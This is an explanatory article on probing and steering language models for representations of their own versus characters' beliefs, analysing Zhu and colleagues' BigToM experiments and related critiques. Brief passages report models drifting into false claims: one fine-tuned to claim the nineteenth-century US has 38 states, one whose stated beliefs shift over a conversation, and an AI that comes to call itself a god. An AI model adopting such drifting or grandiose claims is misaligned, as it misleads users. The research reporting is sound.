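# Do language models represent their own beliefs separately from the beliefs of others?

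## What does it mean to look for beliefs inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. To predict text about people, a model has to keep track of what they believe as well as what is true. If a woman in a story puts her keys in a drawer and her husband moves them while she is out, the likely next sentence depends on both where the keys are and where she thinks they are. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to oneself and others "theory of mind". They and computer scientists have argued for several years over whether language models have anything like it.

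Most of that argument has been about the answers models give to test questions. Some researchers look inside the network instead. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity and reported that the classifiers could predict both whether a statement was true in a story and whether a character in the story believed it. The title claims more than that, since it treats the truth of the story as the model's own belief. To judge that claim, we need to understand how these networks compute, what such a classifier can establish, and what "own belief" might mean for a language model.

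The answer also matters for empathy. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that theory of mind plays a role in empathy, and Zhu and colleagues hope that their work points towards more empathetic AI. But one argument suggests that representing self and other together could help. If a mind uses a single representation for its own distress and for somebody else's, its aversion to its own distress may carry over to the other's, because nothing inside it marks the difference. It would then have a reason not to hurt others that nobody had to teach it separately. A mind that keeps self and other strictly apart would have to acquire that reason some other way. This argument may not apply to language models, since a belief about keys is very different from distress, and it is not obvious that a language model has any distress to be averse to.

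### From text to activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. These vectors then pass through a long series of processing steps called layers.

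Each layer does two things. Its attention heads, many of them working in parallel, move information from earlier token positions to later ones: a head computes a weight for each token up to and including the current one, and passes on a transformed mixture of their vectors in proportion to those weights. After that, a small conventional network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither step overwrites what was there before. Both add their output to a running vector at that position, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update at layer ℓ as

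h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h is the residual stream and h′(ℓ) is the stream just after the attention step. The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything that heads and MLPs have added so far.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in" to show how a language model must gather information to predict the next token. The model makes this prediction using only the last layer's output vector at the last position, which here is the position of "in". So all the information that makes "Louisiana" likely and "banana" unlikely has to reach that position by the last layer.

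An activation is the vector of numbers that part of a network, such as an attention head, produces while processing a text. Activations differ from text to text, while the network's weights stay fixed after training. To study what a network has computed about a story, researchers often take the activations at the final token, because information flows only forwards through the text and only those activations can depend on the whole story.

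Language models are trained in two phases. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then uses instruction examples, human preferences or reinforcement learning to turn this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

### What a successful probe establishes

A probe is a second and much simpler model, which researchers train on activations to predict a label. Take the kind that Zhu and colleagues used. Let x be the activation of one attention head after the model has processed a story and a statement about it, and let y be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The probe computes

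ŷ = σ(x·w + b),

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until ŷ comes as close as possible to the labels. The language model itself does not change. The researchers then try the probe on examples that it has not met, and if it does clearly better than chance, the label is linearly decodable from that head. In geometrical terms w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a given activation lies. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the procedure to inferring from a brain scan, and nothing else, whether a person takes a claim to be true.

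Researchers use a simple classifier because a more powerful one might learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang devised a check for this, which Belinkov (2021) reviews in *Probing Classifiers*. They train the same probe on randomised labels, which it can get right only by memorising, and subtract this accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. The difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones, which suggests that some of the non-linear probes' success came from memorisation and not from anything in the network.

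Even a clean result doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe found. Belinkov counts this among the main limitations of the method, because researchers train the probe separately on representations from an already trained model, and the procedure doesn't check what later layers do with them. Similarly, a good enough instrument could recover information about traffic from the vibrations in the walls of a house, even though the house makes no use of it. In a synthetic experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes could predict a property considerably better than chance even when the researchers had scattered it through the data as random noise, so that it didn't help with the task the network had learned.

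To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to intervene. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs and see whether its answers change. If they push along the direction w and the model gives a different answer about the story, the direction has at least some influence. This matters for belief in particular because, for Herrmann and Levinstein, an internal representation of truth is a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false and then uses the tag to work out what to output. A probe alone can only find a candidate for the tag. Even when steering changes the model's behaviour, Barez and colleagues point out that the direction may be just one of several structures in the network that carry the same concept.

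### The false-belief task and Noor's milk

A probe for belief needs labelled examples in which belief and truth differ. Psychologists have had a way to construct these since 1983, when Wimmer and Perner introduced the false-belief task to find out at what age children understand that other people can be wrong. According to Keller and Eisenmann, children develop this understanding between the ages of four and six. In the task, a child watches a character put an object in one place, then watches someone move it while the character is away. The child is then asked where the character will look for it. A child who names the object's real location has reported the truth instead of the character's belief. The belief has to be false because, if the character had watched the move, a child with no grasp of other minds could answer correctly just by saying where the object is.

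The classic stories are less useful for testing language models because the stories and their answers may have appeared in the training text. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues therefore built a new collection, BigToM, described in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). They wrote a template with slots for what a character wants, does, sees and believes, and for an event that changes the situation with or without the character seeing it. They had GPT-4 fill the slots for 200 scenarios, then combined the resulting sentences into 25 versions of each, making 5,000 test items. The versions share most of their wording, so differences in a model's answers are hard to attribute to topic or style.

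In one scenario, a customer asks Noor, a barista, for a cappuccino with oat milk, and she fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker who did not hear the request then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. Zhu and colleagues paired each version with a statement that the pitcher contains oat milk and a statement that it contains almond milk, then gave each of the four combinations two labels. The protagonist label records whether Noor would consider the statement true, and the oracle label records whether an all-knowing spectator would.

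| Story | Statement | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | True | True |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | False | False |
| Noor does not see the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | False | True |
| Noor does not see the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | True | False |

When Noor sees the swap, the label for her belief matches the label for the truth, so a probe trained only on such stories could predict her belief every time by detecting the truth. When she misses the swap, the two labels are opposites. Across the whole table they agree twice and disagree twice, so a probe that detected only the truth would predict Noor's belief no better than chance.

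The labels also differ in how much computation they require. The oracle label depends only on the statement, so almond is right and oat is wrong whatever Noor saw. The label for Noor's belief depends on both the statement and whether she was watching. If she was, almond is right for her and oat is wrong; if she wasn't, the reverse is true. Neither fact predicts this label by itself, and neither does a weighted sum of the two, because the label is a form of "exclusive or". So if a linear probe recovers Noor's belief, an earlier part of the network must already have combined the two facts. The probe can't show whether the network goes on to use the result.

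### What "the model's own belief" could mean

Zhu and colleagues found that probes could predict the oracle label, and concluded from this that the model develops representations of "its own belief status". This conclusion might mean at least three things.

The simplest is what is true in the story, which is what the oracle label records by definition. Keeping track of this does not require believing it in any ordinary sense. A reader of Conan Doyle knows that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street without believing that Holmes ever existed.

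The model also learned facts about the world in training, for instance that the Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. This knowledge doesn't help with the contents of Noor's pitcher, because the pitcher exists only in the story. But a text can also contradict what the model learned, and Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured what then happens inside four models of modest size. For each statement, they computed a "truth vector", the difference between the model's activations when it was about to give a true response and when it was about to give a false one. They did this once with a relevant passage before the statement and once without. The angle between the two vectors was close to a right angle in the early layers and dropped sharply in the middle ones, but never to zero. A passage that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector further than one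 that agreed with it. In three of the four models, the angle grew again in the later layers when the passage contradicted what the model had learned.

Learned knowledge still seems to affect the model when a text supplies its own facts, so a probe for "truth" might be responding to that knowledge, to the text, or to a mixture of the two. However, the two prompts used to make each truth vector differ only in whether they tell the model to support or refute the statement, so the vector may reflect the instruction as well as truth.

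Finally, "the model's own belief" could mean what the assistant stands by when asked. The assistant is the character a model answers as after post-training, and Anthropic's *The persona selection model* distinguishes this character from the network that produces it. On this view, one can discuss what the assistant believes, much as one discusses what Hamlet believes, without deciding whether the network believes anything. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) denies that the underlying model has any beliefs of its own. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) also distinguishes the character from the network, but claims that to the extent a post-trained model has a self at all, that self is the assistant.

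What the assistant says can differ from what the model learned. *The persona selection model* describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. It claimed that the United States has 38 states, although it had presumably seen the correct number, 50, many times in pre-training. Less drastic shifts can happen during a conversation, without any change to the weights. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and queries about safety.

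Standing by a sentence also requires more than processing it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, describe a speaker, Robin, who says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This is absurd if she is making the claim herself, but it makes sense if a teacher has asked her to read the first half off a worksheet and add a comment. Most of the twelve models tested distinguished the two cases. Reading aloud raised acceptance of Robin's sentence by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they did not, compared with 6 and 15 points for an ordinary control sentence. These are judgements about a speaker, and the researchers suspect that the models were applying a remembered rule about such sentences, so the result is not evidence about what the models themselves believe.

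The distinction still matters in Noor's case. In the probing set-up, the model receives a story and a statement, with no question or instruction. The assistant has asserted nothing, and "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" is closer to the line on Robin's worksheet than to a claim that someone vouches for.

The oracle label records what is true in the story, but it doesn't show what the probe has found in the activations. The direction might only track the text at hand. It might equally be the one the network uses for facts about the world, or one that shapes what the assistant would say if asked. We can't tell which from Noor's story, because the model learned nothing about her pitcher in training and nobody has asked the assistant about it.

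## Can a character's belief and the truth of the story be decoded separately?

Zhu and colleagues ran their experiment on two openly available models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, each with about seven billion weights. They gave the model a BigToM story followed by a statement about it, and recorded what every attention head produced at the final token. Mistral has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each pair of story and statement yielded 1,024 activations. For each head the researchers trained one logistic probe to predict the oracle label and another to predict the protagonist label. They fitted the probes by minimising the usual loss for such a classifier,

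L = −(1/N) Σ [y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)],

where N is the number of examples. The loss is largest when a probe gives a high probability to the wrong label.

Many of Mistral's heads, in all but the earliest layers, predicted the oracle label accurately, and those in the middle layers did best. The protagonist label was much harder to predict. Most heads did no better than guessing, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy on examples outside the training data.

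The 80% figure is slightly high. When the researchers repeated the training on 100 random splits of the data, the best head for the protagonist label averaged 78.3%. The top score among 1,024 heads on a single split is probably due partly to luck.

They also trained a third kind of probe, which predicts both labels at once. The two labels can combine in four ways, and the probe gives a probability to each:

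ŷ = softmax(x·W + b).

Here W holds four lists of weights, one for each combination, and b holds four constants. The softmax function turns the four resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the probe predicts the combination with the highest score.

| Label | Accuracy from guessing | Best head in Mistral-7B, mean of 100 splits | Layers of the ten best heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 50% | 97.8% | 13 to 15 |
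| Protagonist | 50% | 78.3% | 10 |
| Both at once | 25% | 79.0% | 12 to 16 |

DeepSeek showed the same general pattern, with higher accuracy on the oracle label than on the protagonist label. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) repeated the procedure on LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that takes video as well as text, and again found many heads from which a probe could predict the protagonist's belief.

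A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), takes the result to mean that the models represent a distinction between self and other. The next section covers whether the oracle label has anything to do with a self. It also isn't clear that the probes found beliefs, because the way the researchers built the labels means the probes could have detected something simpler.

### What a probe could learn from these labels

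In Noor's story, the oracle label is always "true" for almond milk and "false" for oat milk. In the other stories that Zhu and colleagues print, something also changes, the character either notices or doesn't, and the true statement describes the situation after the change.

A probe could therefore score well by detecting that a statement matches the later of two descriptions in the text. In many stories it could also do well just by detecting a bad outcome, because the true statement is the one in which a monkey has eaten the mangoes, a cat has crushed the tomatoes or a seagull has torn the fishing net. The 97.8% accuracy shows that the heads carry information that correlates with truth in these stories. Distinguishing truth from later mention or bad outcomes would require stories in which the change fails or someone reverses it.

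The protagonist label also depends on whether Noor was watching, and no weighted sum of the two facts gives it. To see why, let s be 1 if the statement names almond milk and 0 if it names oat milk, and let v be 1 if Noor saw the swap and 0 if she did not. The four possible cases are the corners of a square, and each corner has a protagonist label:

| | Statement names oat milk (s = 0) | Statement names almond milk (s = 1) |
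|---|---|---|
| Noor saw the swap (v = 1) | False | True |
| Noor did not see it (v = 0) | True | False |

A linear probe with access only to s and v would have to separate the two "true" corners of the square from the two "false" corners with a straight line. No straight line can do this, because the diagonal joining the "true" corners crosses the diagonal joining the "false" corners.

We can confirm algebraically that no such line exists. Suppose the probe computes a score a·s + c·v + b and answers "true" when the score is positive. The two "true" corners require b > 0 and a + c + b > 0, which add up to a + c + 2b > 0. The two "false" corners require a + b < 0 and c + b < 0, which add up to a + c + 2b < 0, contradicting the first sum.

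A linear probe can succeed only if the network's activations also contain the product s·v, which is 1 when the statement names almond milk and Noor saw the swap, and 0 otherwise. With that product, the score ½ − s − v + 2sv is positive in both "true" cases and negative in both "false" ones.

A straight line can still get three of the four corners right, so a probe could in principle predict Noor's belief with 75% accuracy without any combination. Zhu and colleagues tested their best heads against this figure. The top head averaged 78.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 77.4% to 79.2%, which is only about three points above 75%. The interval describes the variation between random splits of one collection of stories, and a new collection might vary more.

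The result is somewhat better than the three points suggest, because logistic regression wouldn't normally reach 75% with s and v alone. When all four cases are equally common, its best fit gives both facts a weight of zero, so the probe scores at chance, and most heads did score near 50%. The heads in layer 10 therefore probably contain some combination of the two facts, though a weak one.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a probe with a hidden layer of 256 units, and accuracy rose overall. They suggest that some heads represent beliefs non-linearly. However, this probe can compute the product s·v itself, so it could succeed on a head that held only the two separate facts.

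Another reason for caution is that networks seem to contain combinations of this kind that serve no purpose. In experiments discussed in the LessWrong thread *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, linear probes could detect "exclusive or" combinations of features that nobody expected to be useful, such as whether a text began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not".

One commenter suggested that this happens by interference. If the presence of one feature slightly but systematically changes how the network computes another, a probe can pick up the combination although nothing in the network was meant to compute it. Another commenter tried to reproduce the effect with "Alice" and the sentiment of product reviews. Probes for the separate features exceeded 90%, but those for the combination reached at most 75%.

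Unlike these arbitrary combinations, Noor's belief is useful for predicting text about people. But a probe that beats 75% by three points could be reading either a representation of her belief or a by-product of interference. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, by Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, later added control tasks meant to rule out such by-products. Another section below covers the results.

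The four-way probe gets both labels right 79% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, but this isn't stronger evidence, because the probe requires less of the network. Each combination of labels corresponds to exactly one corner of the square. For example, "protagonist true, oracle false" is the case in which the statement names oat milk and Noor missed the swap.

The probe therefore only has to identify the corner, and s and v are enough for that. It can give each corner a score that is highest at that corner, lower at its two neighbours and lowest at the opposite corner. Each score is a weighted sum of s and v plus a constant, so the probe doesn't need their product. Zhu and colleagues take the four-way result to show that single heads can indicate whether the character and the oracle share a belief. But in these stories they share a belief exactly when the character saw the change,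 and whether she did is explicit in the text.

This would also explain why the heads that did best on the four-way task differ from those that did best on the protagonist label. A head in layer 12 can carry both facts without combining them. Only the probe for the protagonist label alone tests whether the network has computed what Noor believes, and it gave the weakest result of the three kinds of probe.

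### Steering the answers

Zhu and colleagues next asked whether the directions they had found affect what the models answer. They used a method from *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which had introduced it to make a model's answers more truthful. The method ranks the heads by the accuracy of their probes and changes only the best K of them, so as to disturb the model as little as possible. While the model writes its answer, each chosen head's output changes from

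Att(x) to Att(x) + α·σ·θ,

where θ is the direction to push in, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α sets the strength of the push. The researchers chose K and α by trying a range of values, and settled on 16 heads for Mistral.

The test was BigToM's Forward Belief task, in which the model reads a story that mentions whether a character noticed a change, then chooses between two statements of what the character believes. Each of the 100 scenarios had a version where the character notices the change and a version where she doesn't. A model that ignores this difference can still get one version of every scenario right, so the most informative figure is the share of scenarios in which it gets both right.

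The researchers compared pushes in four directions: a random one, one that raised the probability of the protagonist label, one that lowered the probability of the oracle label, and one from the four-way probe that pointed towards "protagonist true, oracle false".

| Model and direction | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no steering | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
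| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Towards protagonist true | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Away from oracle true | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Towards protagonist true, oracle false | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, no steering | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Towards protagonist true | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Away from oracle true | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Towards protagonist true, oracle false | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

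Without steering, Mistral usually reported what was true in the story, regardless of what the character had seen. This was a weakness of small models; GPT-4 got both versions right in 97% of scenarios. Steering towards "protagonist true, oracle false" doubled Mistral's accuracy on the stories in which the character missed the change, from 33% to 66%, and nearly doubled the share of scenarios with both versions right. Steering did no obvious damage to the model, whose score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 57.5 to 57.7.

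In DeepSeek, accuracy on the missed changes rose almost as much, from 47% to 74%. But the share of scenarios in which the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%, while the random push had raised it to 40%.

Pushing towards "protagonist true" alone had almost no effect in either model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the oracle signal may have overpowered it. Another possible explanation, based on the square, is that "Noor would consider this true" applies to "oat" in one version of the story and to "almond" in the other, so pushing in that direction favours neither milk. "Protagonist true, oracle false" applies only to statements that name oat milk, so pushing towards it favours oat in every story.

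### Better reasoning, or a bias towards the earlier state?

So steering may only have biased the models towards answering with the state before the change, without improving their reasoning about belief. That answer is right when the character missed the change but wrong when she saw it.

Accuracy on stories in which the character misses a change can't settle this by itself. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) steered a different model, Gemma-3-4B, and raised its accuracy on BigToM questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. They attribute the gain to the processing of emotion. But they scored only stories of this kind, so a bias towards answering with the earlier state would have produced the same gain. The steered model also still scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

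The figures from Zhu and colleagues allow a better test, because they cover both versions of each scenario. Subtracting the share with both versions right from each accuracy gives the number of scenarios, out of 100, in which the model got only one version right:

| | Both right | Right only when the character missed the change | Right only when she saw it | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before | 31 | 2 | 64 | 3 |
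| Mistral-7B, after | 58 | 8 | 27 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-7B, before | 37 | 10 | 36 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-7B, after | 38 | 36 | 25 | 1 |

If a model is right only when the character missed the change, it has named the earlier state in both versions of the scenario, apart from the occasional invalid answer. DeepSeek did this in 10 scenarios before steering and 36 after. In total, it gave the same answer to both versions, getting one right and one wrong, in 46 scenarios before steering and 61 after. Its answers depended less on what the character saw after steering, which is the opposite of what better reasoning about belief would produce.

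Much of the apparent gain from steering may be a preference for the letter a). The researchers list every answer that steering turned from right to wrong or from wrong to right, 59 of them from DeepSeek. In 56 of those, the model switched from option b) to option a). Option a) was the earlier state in 45 of these cases, so a preference for a) is hard to separate from a preference for the earlier state. But in the other 11, DeepSeek moved to a) even though it was the later state.

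Mistral's result is harder to dismiss. If steering had made the model name the earlier state every time, many scenarios would have ended up in the second column, but only 8 did. Most of the scenarios that changed category went from "right only when she saw it" to "both right".

A milder bias could still improve accuracy without making the model any better at telling the two versions apart. Suppose that when the character misses the change, the story already makes Mistral slightly more likely to answer with the earlier state, but not enough to overcome its strong tendency to answer with the actual state. A constant push towards the earlier state would then correct the answers that were nearly right and leave most of the others unchanged.

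A rough calculation shows that this is possible. Assume that each answer depends on a score with normally distributed noise, equally wide in both versions. A constant push big enough to raise accuracy on missed changes from 33% to 66% would then lower accuracy on noticed changes from 95% to about 79%. The measured figure was 85%, and with only 100 stories that isn't far enough from 79% to exclude a constant push. (The same calculation predicts 46% for DeepSeek, where the measured figure was 63%. That is a poor fit, as one would expect if the letter mattered too.)

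Mistral's written answers also support this. Steering changed whether 43 of them were graded correct. In 40, the model switched its answer to the earlier state, and in the other three it gave only the correct letter, which the grading procedure didn't accept. Some steered answers include a note that places the belief in the past. When asked about a bonsai grower who has just watched the wind snap off his tree's overgrown branches, the steered model answered that he believes the branches are overgrown and added "(initially)".

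Unsteered Mistral had attributed the wrong belief to the character in only 17 of the 33 answers that steering corrected. In another 13, it had described the belief correctly but put the wrong letter in front of it. For example, it answered "b) Kofi believes the weather is perfect for sailing (but he is wrong)", where b) was the option about an approaching storm. In the remaining three, it had chosen the wrong letter but written that the character didn't know about the change.

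The table of directions contains evidence on both sides. Steering Mistral away from "oracle true" raised accuracy on missed changes from 33% to 49%. The oracle label only distinguishes the earlier state from the later one and holds no information about what the character believes, so this part of the gain looks like a bias towards the earlier state. But steering towards "protagonist true, oracle false" raised accuracy to 66%, with about the same loss on stories where the character saw the change. The four-way direction therefore adds something that helps Mistral, which may be a signal that the character wasn't looking. Such a signal would also favour the earlier state, but might do so more selectively.

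So a bias accounts for most of the effect of steering in DeepSeek, and much of that bias is towards one answer letter. In Mistral, a bias could account for most of the gain, perhaps all of it. Steering shows that these directions influence the models' answers, which the probes could not show, but it doesn't show that they do so by changing what the model takes the character to believe.

### Do the directions carry over to other tasks?

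If a direction represents belief, it should affect the model's answers on any task that depends on belief, and BigToM has two more such tasks. In Forward Action, the model predicts what the character will do. In Backward Belief, it reads what the character did and infers what she believes, without being told whether she noticed the change. GPT-4 got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right in 79% of the Forward Action scenarios but only 40% of the Backward Belief ones.

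Zhu and colleagues trained separate probes for each task and found that heads that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and that their probe directions were similar. They then used the "protagonist true, oracle false" directions from Forward Belief, unchanged, to steer the models on the other two tasks.

| Task and model | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
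|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Action, Mistral-7B | 0.92 → 0.90 | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.26 → 0.33 |
| Forward Action, DeepSeek-7B | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.48 → 0.57 | 0.31 → 0.37 |
| Backward Belief, Mistral-7B | 0.91 → 0.73 | 0.22 → 0.38 | 0.16 → 0.22 |
| Backward Belief, DeepSeek-7B | 0.64 → 0.57 | 0.50 → 0.57 | 0.29 → 0.28 |

The directions clearly have some effect beyond the task they came from. On Forward Action, both models gained nine or ten points on missed changes and lost two on the others. On Backward Belief, the gains and losses nearly cancel. Mistral gained 16 points on missed changes and lost 18 on the others, while DeepSeek gained seven and lost seven. A bias towards the earlier state would produce this pattern, which appears in the task where the story doesn't mention whether the character noticed the change.

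To find out why the directions carry over, Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral only the stories and calculated which words most affected how far the activations lay along them. The influential words described what the character wanted and first did, the event that changed things, and whether the character noticed it. They point out that these are the facts needed to infer both the character's belief and the truth. The same facts also determine s and v, so a direction that merely represented both s and v would be sensitive to the same words.

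The researchers also tried ToMi, a collection of stories written in short numbered sentences. In one story, Evelyn leaves the cellar while a belt is in the bathtub, and Owen then moves the belt to an envelope. Heads that did well on BigToM tended to do well on ToMi, with a correlation of 0.86 between their accuracies. Steering Mistral with the directions from BigToM raised its accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%, and on all questions from 66.0% to 67.9%. So the directions don't depend on BigToM's phrasing. But Evelyn will look for the belt in the bathtub, where it was before Owen moved it, so in this story too a bias towards the earlier state would give the right answer.

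## Is the all-knowing reader's view the model's own belief?

Noor misses the swap because she is looking elsewhere, but the model processes the whole story, including the swap. If the model forms any view about the pitcher, it should be that the pitcher contains almond milk, which is also what the oracle label records. This is the best reason to accept the claim by Zhu and colleagues that the oracle label captures the model's own belief. Mistral's answers without steering also fit the claim, since it usually named the actual state of affairs even when it was asked what a character believed. When young children do this in a false-belief task, a common explanation is that their own knowledge interferes.

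However, a model that simply repeated the last state in the story would give the same default answers. And even a model that follows a story perfectly need not believe it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests how well a model distinguishes fiction from reality by comparing the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word after prompts such as "Is X real or fictional? It is". The average probability of "real" was 0.994 for real rivers, minerals and the like, and 0.002 for well-known fictional ones. So a model can keep track of what happens on a fictional river and still classify the river as made up. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats statements about fictional things as neither true nor false, even when the model may have seen them in training.

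The labels also can't distinguish the model's belief from the truth, because the text of these stories always tells the model what happened. To separate the two, researchers would need stories that the model gets wrong, perhaps because the milk changes too often for the model to track. A probe that made the same mistakes as the model's answers would probably have found something the answers depend on. If the probe stayed right while the answers went wrong, the network would contain the correct information without using it in its answers.

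### A story that contradicts what the model learned

Another test would use a story that contradicts the model's training, such as one in which the Eiffel Tower has always stood in Rome. Researchers could train an oracle probe on ordinary BigToM stories and apply it, unchanged, to the statement "The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome". An output of "true" would mean that the probe was tracking the story, and "false" would mean that it was picking up what the model learned in training. The researchers could then add a question, either "Where is the tower in this story?" or "Where is the tower really?" If the probe's output changed with the question, it would be responding to what the assistant was about to say, since the story would be the same.

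Existing experiments suggest that the probe would mostly follow the story. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), researchers used three kinds of probe on four models to measure how a passage of context changed the probability that a sentence was true. Supporting and contradicting passages both changed it. When the researchers moved a premise along the probe's direction inside the network, related conclusions moved too. In Noor's case, the premise would be the coworker's swap and the conclusion would be that the pitcher holds almond milk. But irrelevant passages also changed the probability a good deal, so such directions don't track only what follows from the text.

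*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tested a Gemma model on a conversation it had not written, in which an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. As the conversation went on, the model's internal representation of which answers were factual stayed roughly the same for general questions, but it reversed for questions tied to the conversation, so that false answers came to look more factual than true ones.

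This would explain how a model could represent almond milk in Noor's pitcher as true without changing its view of Paris. It doesn't settle what would happen with the tower in Rome, where the story is about something the model has learned about.

### Looking for truth without labels

Zhu and colleagues could only train the oracle probe because they already knew what was true in each story. Labels of this kind record what researchers take to be true, which may differ from what a model believes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". It rescales the activations for each ending separately, to remove the obvious difference between the two words.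 A probe then assigns a probability p⁺ to the "Yes" text and p⁻ to the "No" text, and training minimises

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

summed over all the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises a probe for avoiding a decision. A probe that gives 0.5 to both texts has a loss of 0.25, while one that gives 1 to either text and 0 to the other has a loss of zero.

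Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the models directly. Probes also transferred between unrelated tasks, which Burns and colleagues took as a sign that models may have a general representation of truth.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking features other than truth. Suppose h is any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, and the probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − h]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The loss is zero even though the probe ignores whether the answers are true. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, since that depends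 on which features are prominent in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how adding a prominent feature to prompts affects probes. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed". The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes instead predicted which word had been added.

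In another version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of the review. The researchers chose that opinion at random. The prompt ended with "What do you think? I think it is", followed by "positive" or "negative". The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. An instruction-trained model showed a similar pattern, but the researchers had to make Alice repeat herself emphatically to get an equally clear result.

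They also tried a prompt that left Alice's opinion unstated but explained that she dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company. Almost half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search predicted her wrong answers about companies, even though they differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Two simpler methods still predicted the right answers.

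Farquhar and colleagues do not conclude that the probes found Alice's belief. When her opinion was explicit, a probe could have succeeded just by detecting whether the last word of the prompt matched the word she had used. Noor's story has a similar problem, since a probe may respond to how a statement matches the text even if the model has no representation of belief.

Their result doesn't directly undermine the oracle probe, because that probe was trained with labels, which specify the feature to look for. A probe trained with labels worked well in all of their experiments. But Farquhar and colleagues also argue that representing the beliefs of many people, political groups and cultures would help a model predict internet text. Each of these sets of beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own. The all-knowing spectator of a story could be one more of these viewpoints, and the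 labels can't show whether the model treats it differently from the rest.

### Four conditions for calling it a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet before we call it a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the probe's readings are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. The reasoning is that beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if they help explain its success, and mostly false ones wouldn't. The oracle probe passes easily on BigToM, with 97.8% accuracy. But an earlier probe, by Azaria and Mitchell, also exceeded 80% on common facts, and its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences containing "not". In Noor's story, such a sentence would be "The pitcher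 does not contain oat milk". This is true but mentions the earlier milk, so a probe that had only learned to detect the later state would probably get it wrong.

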